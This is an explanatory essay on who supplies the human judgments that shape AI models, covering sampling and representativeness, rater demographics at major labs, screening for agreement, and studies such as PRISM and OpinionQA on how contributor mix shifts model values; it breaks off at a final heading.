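# Representative sampling, selection by lot and reweighting of the people whose values shape AI

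## What makes a group of contributors representative?

AI language models produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt, and they learn to do this from very large collections of human writing. That training does not settle how a model ought to behave, so the companies that build models also collect human judgments, such as comparisons of answers, proposed rules and votes on those rules. Each judgment is a value input, and anyone who supplies one, paid or unpaid, is a contributor. A few thousand contributors can shape a model that many millions of people use. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a way to involve the public in this work, cites research suggesting that the values models express tend to reflect "a limited slice of society".

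Finding more representative contributors is an obvious response, but "representative" has several meanings, and a group can fit one but not another.

### Where people's judgments enter a model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contrasts subjective questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, with factual ones, such as what the capital of France is. A model asked whether abortion is wrong could set out the main positions without taking a side, give a verdict, or ask what prompted the question and reply with sympathy. None of these is a factual mistake, so choosing between them expresses a preference about values. When OpenAI presented CoVal, a set of scoring criteria that originated with a crowd of contributors, it described people making such choices as weighing neutrality against guidance, and empathy against directness.

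Many value inputs come from raters, who compare or score model answers. The process that turns their choices into model behaviour is preference training, and its dominant form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank several answers to the same prompt.
2. Where more than one rater has judged the same answers, engineers combine the verdicts, for instance by majority.
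3. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a score to any answer.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step usually uses a simple formula, in which the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If 60% of raters prefer the neutral answer on abortion to the verdict, the gap in scores that best fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the neutral answer. If only 40% prefer the neutral answer, the gap is the same size but favours the verdict. The calculation uses no other information about the public. A majority vote at step 2 would discard even the size of the split, so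 60 to 40 would count the same as 100 to 0.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of ranked pairs but no reward model. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the language model as a reference, then train the working model on the pairs so that each preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. This method is much simpler, but the result depends just as much on the raters.

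Values can also enter a model through a constitution, a list of written principles that a company uses to train or guide the model. In the training method known as constitutional AI, a language model compares answers against those principles in place of the raters. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) lists principles as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible." A principle in favour of balance would push the abortion answer towards setting out positions. Company staff can write the list themselves or derive it from principles that members of the public propose and vote for, as in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

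OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is its Model Spec, which it revises partly in response to public feedback, according to *our approach to the model spec*. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some of the text where the two disagreed. A citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lot, could do similar work more slowly by hearing evidence on how models handle questions about abortion, debating it and recommending a rule.

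These methods can give different results, even with the same people. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, both to write principles for a model and to rate live answers. Participants also scored how important various qualities were to them, and those scores correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one answer over another, though the design of the task may partly explain this. On a scale of 0 to 100, the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. The importance of reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with scores spread widely on both sides. So the choice of contributors probably matters most for contested questions like the one about abortion.

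### From a population to a panel of 1,000

Suppose a company wants 1,000 adults from a country with 40 million adults to decide how its model should answer that question there. The 40 million are the target population, the people whose views the sample should reflect. The company could instead have chosen its own users or the people its answers affect most. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that people who run participatory machine learning projects usually have some such "affected population" in mind, and that who belongs to it is open to dispute.

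The company cannot easily reach 40 million people, so it uses a recruitment platform with 100,000 registered members. These members are the pool, and the 1,000 who take part are the panel.

If the company posts the task and accepts the first 1,000 members who reply, it has a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach and whose chance of selection is unknown. These members selected themselves twice, first by joining the platform and then by opening this task. A task about abortion may well attract people with strong views on it.

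The company could set quotas instead. A quota is a minimum and maximum number of panel members with a given characteristic, such as 490 to 530 women. Once a group is full, the platform turns away further members. The resulting quota sample resembles the population on the characteristics that have quotas. For George Gallup's early opinion polls, interviewers went out to find people to fill the quotas. Kirk and colleagues used matched samples for Britain and the United States, drawn from the online platform Prolific and balanced on age, ethnicity and gender. When they compared the samples with recent census data, they found some remaining skew and corrected for part of it.

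For a probability sample, the company also needs a list of the whole target population, and everyone on it must have a known chance of selection above zero. If the company writes to 10,000 people drawn at random from the list, each adult has a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting a letter. The chances need not be equal. The company could write to young adults at twice the rate of other adults and then count each of their answers half as much.

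But suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 accept. The company knows each person's chance of being invited but not their chance of accepting, so self-selection has returned. *Representation*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, distinguishes the people on the list, the people a researcher selects from it and the people who respond, because error can enter between any two of these groups.

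### How far chance alone can mislead

Suppose 600 of the panel's 1,000 members prefer the neutral answer. If the panel were a random sample and everyone had responded, how close would 60% be to the share of all 40 million adults who prefer it?

The usual measure of sampling error is the 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share holding a view and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly. For a panel of 1,000, it is 3.1 percentage points either way at an even split and barely smaller when 60% hold the view. In about 95 of every 100 random draws of this size, the panel's figure would fall within roughly 3 points of the true one. The size of the country hardly matters, as long as the panel is a small fraction of it.

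The margin of error is much wider for small groups. A minority that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members on the panel, though it could easily have five or fifteen by chance. With ten members, the margin is 31 points. If five of them prefer the neutral answer, the true share in that minority could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the company learns almost nothing. A 10-point margin would take nearly 100 members of the minority, and a 3-point margin would take about 1,000. To include 1,000 of them in proportion to their share of the population, the panel would need 100,000 people.

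The margin of error accounts only for chance in the draw. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to a poll on the presidential election and predicted that Alfred Landon would win with 57% of the vote. He got 38%, according to *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020). The formula gives a margin of 0.06 points for 2.4 million replies, but the poll was wrong by 19 points. *Bit by Bit* warns that published margins are usually "misleadingly small" because they leave out other sources of error. A 3-point margin for a convenience sample of 1,000 raters is therefore a poor guide to its total error.

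### What people mean by "representative"

In three articles published in 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected uses of "representative sampling" from newspapers, science and statistics. Ochsner (2021) summarises their findings in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*. Sometimes the phrase was only general praise for the data. In other cases it meant that nothing had skewed the selection, or that the sample was a miniature of the population, a set of typical cases or a group with someone from every part of the population. Confusion increased as they moved from newspapers to statistics. Kruskal and Mosteller accepted the term only as shorthand for probability sampling, and only if the writer also described the procedure.

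The miniature is perhaps the most intuitive of these ideas. Statistics Canada's *The First Controversy* recounts how the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær argued before the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a carefully chosen part of a population could reflect the whole on a small scale. But people differ in so many ways that a real group can be a miniature only in a few chosen respects. Ochsner repeats a calculation in which eight ordinary characteristics, among them sex, marital status, occupation and income, are each divided into a handful of categories, which together produce 57,600 combinations. A panel of 1,000 people would leave at least 98% of those combinations empty.

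Random selection avoids having to choose which characteristics a group should match, because it ignores all of them, including those nobody has measured. Errors therefore tend to cancel out over many draws, though any single draw can still be unbalanced. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman, who laid much of the groundwork for modern sampling theory, applied the word "representative" to the method of selection rather than the sample it produces. By that definition, a representative method can produce a lopsided panel. Zhao cites a large American mental health survey that selected people as randomly as was practical. Its sample was 47.5% male in a population that was 49.1% male, and the researchers reweighted it.

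Researchers disagree about whether a balanced sample is representative if it wasn't drawn at random. Ochsner's definition excludes quota samples. Zhao argues that social scientists so rarely achieve true random selection that they would do better to check whether a sample is balanced on the features that matter, however they obtained it. Zhao's view is more useful for contributors from an online pool, where the guarantee that comes with a random draw was never available. But it depends heavily on the choice of features. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example in which someone estimates the average length of people's right arms by selecting people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths are so closely related, whereas age and gender are unlikely to predict views on abortion nearly as well.

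Another aim is coverage, which requires each relevant group to have someone on the panel, but not in proportion to its numbers. Coyne similarly distinguishes a diverse group of raters from a representative one, and bases the choice on what the raters are for. A company that wants to know what the community thinks should sample in proportion. If it wants to find out which answers could hurt people, it needs a wide range of raters, because people outside a group may not foresee what would harm it. Finding such harms is a reason to give the 1% minority well over ten seats.

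Choosing people who seem typical is the riskiest way to represent a population. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which readers took as a portrait of America. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but they also looked for one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They then left Muncie's growing Black population out of their results. A company that seeks out "ordinary users" to rate answers could make the same mistake, because someone must first decide who counts as ordinary.

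### Standing for people and acting for them

All of these senses concern how a group resembles or relates to a population, but in politics a representative is often a person entitled to speak for others. Hanna Pitkin separated the two ideas in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A representative can stand for people, as a sample or a portrait does, or act for them, as a lawyer or an elected member does. Representation by people who resemble the represented is called descriptive representation. Pitkin objected that it left "no room for representation as accountability" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*), because resemblance gives the represented no way to instruct or remove their representatives. Its defenders include Anne Phillips, who argued that members of excluded groups bring up interests that everyone else has overlooked.

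American crop statistics show that people can speak for a group without being typical of it. From 1862 a farming magazine, and soon afterwards the Department of Agriculture, relied on volunteers to report on the harvest in their whole district, and valued them for their good judgment. Nobody wanted these men to be like other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report on their own farms alone. They had become examples instead of spokesmen, as Chasalow and Levy put it, so it now mattered whether they were typical. Probability sampling eventually improved the figures, but it also ended the department's long relationship with its volunteers.

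Like the later farmers, a rater who says which abortion answer she prefers is a data point about people like her. An assembly member who votes on a rule for everyone is closer to acting for others, although nobody elected him and the public cannot dismiss him. Some philosophers think a random draw can still confer some authority, while others look for consent or accountability.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* objects that Pitkin's term "standing for" hides a third element, because a picture portrays its subject *as* something. Likewise, a panel balanced on age, ethnicity and gender portrays the public as made up of age groups, ethnic groups and genders. If religion divides people over abortion, that panel could match the census on all three traits and still misrepresent public opinion on the issue.

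## Who are the people whose judgments train AI models?

AI companies have seldom chosen raters to represent a population. Much of the detailed public information about who the raters were comes from short surveys published with research papers between 2020 and 2023. The surveys are small and getting old, but they cover the years when preference training became standard.

### What the surveys found

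To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, whose results Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents, and Americans 17%.

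Anthropic used Upwork too, but most of its data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups of workers. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger general group worked less regularly and mainly did red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful answers). Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous survey with questions similar to OpenAI's.

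| | OpenAI raters | Anthropic general workers | Anthropic select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| With a degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |

OpenAI's raters were mostly young and from outside the United States, while Anthropic's general workers were older and mostly White. Both groups were well educated. Another Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), compares its raters with the US census. Of its 324 workers, 115 answered a survey, and 66% of those had a degree, compared with 32.9% of the US population.

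OpenAI's raters were quite different two years earlier. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 of the people who had rated summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and found that respondents were more likely to be White and American. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors for InstructGPT by demographic group, so the change was probably a by-product of where it recruited.

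The rater pools at Google and DeepMind, its sister company at the time, were also skewed. For LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model, 116 people from a US pool judged whether answers were safe. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that raters aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented, as they had expected from their recruitment method, and acknowledge that the pool may not reflect the model's users. All the raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, according to Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. About 81% were White, close to the national share, but only 3% were 65 or older.

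Volunteers can be even less varied than paid workers. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an open project in which volunteers wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 89.1% of respondents were men and the median age was 26. The survey was posted on the project's Discord chat server and answered by 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, and the most active volunteers were probably the most likely to reply. English and Spanish dominated the conversations, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project.

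### How a pool becomes narrow

The pool of workers starts to narrow when a company decides where to hire. Anthropic tried MTurk's general and international workers, judged their data considerably worse, and then invited only US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. It based that judgment on spot-checks, not a systematic study. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) found that over 80% of MTurk workers were from the United States or India, so the site itself offered a limited choice of countries.

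Pay affects who applies. An hourly rate that is ordinary in California is a good wage in Manila or Dhaka, which may help explain why more than a third of OpenAI's respondents had a master's degree. Pay also affects how much each person contributes. Anthropic paid Upwork contractors by the hour and MTurk workers by the task. The select group contained similar numbers of each, but the MTurk workers took on more tasks, and being paid by the task gave them a reason to work quickly. They usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons each week, which gave them at least four times the influence of the Upwork contractors.

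Language narrows the pool further. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats a good education and excellent English as requirements for high-quality feedback. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so OpenAI had little need for raters who worked in other languages. Even Kirk and colleagues, who aimed for a diverse sample, recruited only English speakers.

Some people try the task and leave, while others do it for months. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The company looked at these workers' conversations and chose its select MTurk workers from among them, favouring sophistication and variety. Anyone who had dropped out or done only a few tasks had no chance of joining. In the red-teaming project, about 50 of some 300 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 20 times as many per person as the other workers.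 A survey that counts every worker once can therefore misrepresent whose judgments are in the data.

### Screening for agreement

OpenAI tested applicants before hiring them for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged "sensitive" text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material. They also ranked model answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Researchers had done the same flagging and ranking, and they looked for applicants who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time, though they did not treat this as a strict cutoff.

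The aim was to find careful people who would notice harmful text, but a test like this cannot easily distinguish carelessness from disagreement. Suppose it has 20 comparisons, of which 15 concern clarity or accuracy and 5 concern contested matters such as abortion. Two equally careful applicants each match the researchers on 14 of the 15 ordinary comparisons. One shares the researchers' outlook and matches them on 4 of the contested ones, for a score of 90%. The other has different values, matches them on none of the 5 and scores 70%. With a strict 75% cutoff, only the first would get the job. If 60% of applicants were like the first and 40% like the second, everyone hired would share the researchers' outlook, however widely the company had advertised, and the reward model would be trained without the other group's judgments.

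It is unclear how far this happened at OpenAI. Only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinions. If the ranking test used similar prompts, an applicant's values would have made little difference to the score. The flagging test is more worrying, because people often disagree about whether political or sexual material is offensive.

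OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. This is some evidence that screening did not strongly select for like-minded people, since they would be expected to agree more often than the unscreened group. But most of the prompts were everyday requests, and people with opposing views on abortion can easily agree on which summary is clearer. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most of its training comparisons, so those data contain little information about where raters disagreed.

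Pressure on raters to agree can continue after hiring. Bai and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers label a small set of "golden" examples, send them to every rater and check who gives the same answers. Raters have an incentive to move towards the researchers' labels, and newcomers towards those of experienced colleagues, so dissenting answers can disappear even if no rater is dismissed.

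Anthropic checked the quality of its raters' writing rather than filtering them by agreement, and they matched its researchers only about 63% of the time. The writing check probably favours educated people, but it does not directly test their opinions. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the answers were harder to choose between. Dismissing people with low scores would have removed some of the raters most willing to discuss hard questions.

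Whether screening for agreement is a mistake depends on what the raters are for. Coyne points out that raters sometimes extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. For that purpose, a company should choose people who agree with it, and it doesn't matter that they are unrepresentative. If the company wants to learn what the community thinks, the same screening is a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues stated openly that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne is more concerned about companies that present raters as independent while keeping control of their answers, since responsibility for a model's behaviour then appears to move from the company to the raters.

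### What companies disclose now

In 2022 Anthropic published its raters' ages, ethnicities, education and disabilities. By 2026 it disclosed much less, giving crowd workers one paragraph in the system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says there that it finds the workers through data work platforms, that they help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that the platforms must share its commitment to fair pay and safe conditions. The paragraph does not include the number of workers, their countries or anything about their backgrounds.

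AI companies are also becoming less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they reveal about their models and their business. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly added companies may explain some of the fall, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index now covers data that companies pay people to create, including where it comes from and what instructions the workers receive. IBM scored 95 overall, which suggests that companies that disclose less do so largely by choice.

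Researchers outside the companies have little data about the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that the available datasets do not reliably identify which rater made which judgment, and usually lack records of workload, breaks and time on task. Without rater identities, nobody can tell whether 20 people or 2,000 produced a dataset. Academic projects can also lack information about their raters. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) did not ask its MTurk raters about themselves and instead cited 2018 figures that put 75% of the site's workers in the United States and 16% in India.

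### From raters to experts, models and written principles

Some judgments require specialist knowledge. Anthropic draws on outside experts when it tests whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example with biological weapons. Its paragraph on crowd workers does not separate specialists from other raters, so readers cannot tell how much ordinary rating work has moved to experts. Coyne argues that expertise is a good basis for choosing raters when there is a fact to get right. A doctor can judge better than most people whether an answer about abortion describes the medical risks correctly, but her training gives her no special standing to decide whether the model should take a side. A pool of doctors would also be even more educated than the pools of 2022.

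Companies can also replace raters with a language model that ranks the answers, which Coyne calls a major new trend. This costs much less than human feedback and did about as well or better on benchmarks in early studies. Some companies may need no raters at all, since several reported to the transparency index in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data.

In constitutional AI, the designers usually choose the principles, which gives them more control than a typical instruction to raters. If a company asks raters to avoid harmful answers, the raters must decide what counts as harm. A constitution is more specific and so contains more of its authors' preferences. Anthropic says that the later stages of Claude's training aim to make its behaviour fit the values in Claude's constitution. Crowd workers still choose between answers, but Anthropic does not disclose, in the card's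 sections on training and crowd workers, how much weight those choices carry.

Staff also had considerable influence under the older method. When collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater correctly following these instructions could have chosen a helpful but risky answer over a cautious one during training and done the opposite during evaluation, without any change in her values.

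When a company trains a model with a constitution, much of the influence passes to the people who draft it. The rest depends on how the model interprets their words. It learned what "harmful" or "balanced" means largely from text by people who were not answering questions about AI. If staff have already written a rule that the model should set out the main positions on abortion, a perfectly balanced pool of raters may change only how well the model follows it. To give the public a say in the rule itself, the company would have to involve them in drafting it, as in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

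## Do different contributors produce different AI values?

An unrepresentative rater pool matters only if its members want different things from a model than other people do. The founding dataset on this question is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected from 1,500 participants in late 2023. Unlike most feedback data, it links every rating to a detailed profile of the participant, so researchers can work out how the results would change if a different group had done the rating.

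### How PRISM works

The British and American samples, matched to the census, had about 300 people each. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region similar numbers. Even so, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

Most participants held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something that divides people in their community or country. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models from a set of 21 answered it. The participant then rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model that scored highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. The models had instructions to stay within 50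 words, so that length would not decide the ratings. Unlike most company raters, the participants had no guidelines on what counts as a good answer.

### Different questions or different tastes?

Two groups can give a model different ratings simply because they ask it about different things. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, then tested whether a participant's background predicted the topic. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 1%. But different groups' messages still overlapped a lot. In 84% of the small clusters of similar messages, the people who wrote the messages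 were at least as varied as a random draw of participants.

To compare ratings more fairly, Kirk and colleagues kept only the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. The models' ranking still depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. But the type of conversation also changed the ranking, and random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Some of the regional differences are therefore probably due to chance or to what people in each region asked.

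The clearest comparison is between people who asked the same question, because the question can't then explain why they rated answers differently. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. People within clusters like this still rated answers differently, but fourteen people are too few to tell whether religion was the reason.

If raters write their own prompts, a company has to consider imbalances both in who the raters are and in who writes about each topic. Even if the pool matched the world's population exactly, the reward model would learn about abortion mainly from Americans if they wrote most of the messages about it.

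### Choosing one model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues next tested what happens when a few people choose a model that everyone must use. They drew a panel at random from the American sample, found the model the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the whole sample. They repeated the draw many times and did the same for Britain. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from the full sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over.

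The study measured welfare in two ways: the average rating people gave the chosen model, and how often people rated it highest in the opening round. It compared two ways of drawing a panel using a strict test called first-order stochastic dominance. Method A dominates method B if, for every value of t, a panel drawn by A is no more likely than one drawn by B to choose a model with average welfare of t or less.

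Larger representative panels generally did better than smaller ones. Panels of 100 American men did worse for the sample as a whole than panels of 100 drawn from everyone, and choosing a panel from a single group tended to hurt people outside it. But panels of 100 White people appeared to do better on average than representative panels of the same size, although non-White people did worse under them.

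A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose White people are 75% of a population and rate model X at 70 and model Y at 66, while everyone else rates X at 55 and Y at 63. The average rating is 66.25 for X and 65.25 for Y, so X is slightly better by that measure. On an all-White panel the average gap would be four points, so the panel will usually choose X. On a representative panel it would be only one point, so chance differences in who is selected will lead the panel to choose Y much more often. The all-White panel therefore picks the model with the higher average more reliably, but each time it picks X, everyone else gets a model they rate eight points lower than Y.

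No model came close to being everyone's favourite. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite when it appeared beside three randomly picked models, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. That figure could only be lower if the model were compared with all 20 rivals at once.

The panels came from the same 300 or so people whose welfare was measured, so a panel of 100 included about a third of the people it was choosing for. A real panel choosing for millions of strangers would probably do somewhat worse. The panels also chose between finished models, which is simpler than training a new model on each group's ratings.

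### Whose opinions do trained models express?

Another approach is to start with a model's answers and look for the people who would give them. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The polls include answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question, the researchers compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it.

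The measure accounts for how far apart the answers are by using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, counting each movement as the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. A question with N ordered answers scores 1 − distance/(N − 1), and the overall score is the average across questions.

Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group divides evenly between the first two. If a model puts all its probability on the second answer, half of that probability must move one step to match the group, so the distance is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If the model puts all its probability on "not at all", the distance is 2.5 and the score is 0.17.

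Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups were closer to American opinion as a whole than any of the models were. Base models, which have learned only from existing text, were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The scores for two OpenAI models show the change:

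| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model was further from all four groups, but it had moved least from liberals and the well paid. It was further away partly because it typically gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, even on questions that divide people. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%, which exaggerates liberal opinion.

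It is unclear whether OpenAI's raters caused its models to reflect the views of rich American liberals. The raters were well educated and included almost nobody over 65, an age group whose views all nine models reflected poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Many of OpenAI's raters were also Filipino or Bangladeshi, and there is no obvious reason why they would share the views of rich American liberals. The company's instructions, its screening or other training data could have had the same effect. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like its base models.

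Later tests gave mixed results, which show that preference training does not push every model towards the views of liberal graduates. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the OpinionQA test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found it closer to Democrats (0.709) than to Republicans (0.662). *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open-source reward models, which fitted less-educated people from the American South best. The models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, but how well a model fitted people overall depended more on the model than on the group.

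However, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) again found a tendency to caricature. When simulating the opinions of different groups, base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while models with further training roughly doubled them.

### Changing only the mix

Finished models differ in many ways besides their contributors, so comparing them cannot isolate the contributors' effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, kept everything but the contributors the same. They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then made 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

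On subjects the training had covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, a model would typically side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. On other subjects, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. DPO exaggerated the imbalance more than training that ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect. However, every simulated Democrat in this experiment gave the majority Democratic answer. Real groups disagree among themselves, so answers from a real pool would provide a weaker signal.

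Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, kept some of that disagreement by drawing simulated feedback from the full range of answers in each party. They trained one copy of a model on feedback that was 90% Democratic and another on feedback that was 90% Republican, then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers 12%, 21% or 41% of the time, depending on the model. In all 15 pairs of copies, the one with mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average.

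Some of those differences may be random, because Törnberg and colleagues did not train two copies on the same mix for comparison. But random differences would not favour the expected party every time. In a smaller test with one model, the two copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned from its own audience, and on 4% when both learned from the whole population. The make-up of a pool can therefore change a model's answers, at least when the pool is very lopsided and the questions divide the groups.

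### Can demographics predict a person's ratings?

Several studies have found that knowing a rater's age, gender or education barely helps predict their ratings, which is surprising if groups differ this much.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 5,002 Americans' toxicity ratings of social media comments. Their starting model had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's ratings. They added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes. The real groups did not improve predictions any more than the random ones. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, predictions for women scored 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones.

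The title refers to the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950. It is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. White raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but this is weak evidence about any particular White rater.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the result. They argue that each rater had judged too few comments, often about 20, to train a separate layer per person, and that single traits are too crude. Using toxicity ratings from the same source, they built a model that combined eight traits, including politics and religion. It scored 0.645 out of 1, compared with 0.543 for a model with a layer for each rater and no demographic information.

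But a detailed enough demographic profile can identify a person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained models to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. Adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identification number for each rater improved them much more. With the number included, the demographic traits made no real difference. The traits helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique and therefore identified them. They were almost useless for predicting ratings by new people.

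This may explain part of Zhang and Çöltekin's improvement. They tested their model on new comments, but about two-thirds of the raters in their toxicity test had also been in the training data.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for patterns in the ratings directly, allowing for some people being harsher raters than others and some texts being nastier. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait had a reliable effect by itself. Some traits did matter for particular kinds of text. In one dataset, the number of hateful words in a text affected older raters' ratings more than younger raters'.

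Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied comments on which ratings split into opposing camps, and found that gender and race consistently explained some of the split. They also showed that such differences are easy to miss because they can cancel out in the totals, for example when women rate one comment more harshly than men do and men rate another more harshly than women do. The same problem could affect *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), in which 550 raters chose between actions in everyday scenarios. The raters' overall tendency to favour actions that showed a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders, but this similarity could hide disagreements about individual scenarios.

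### How both findings can be true

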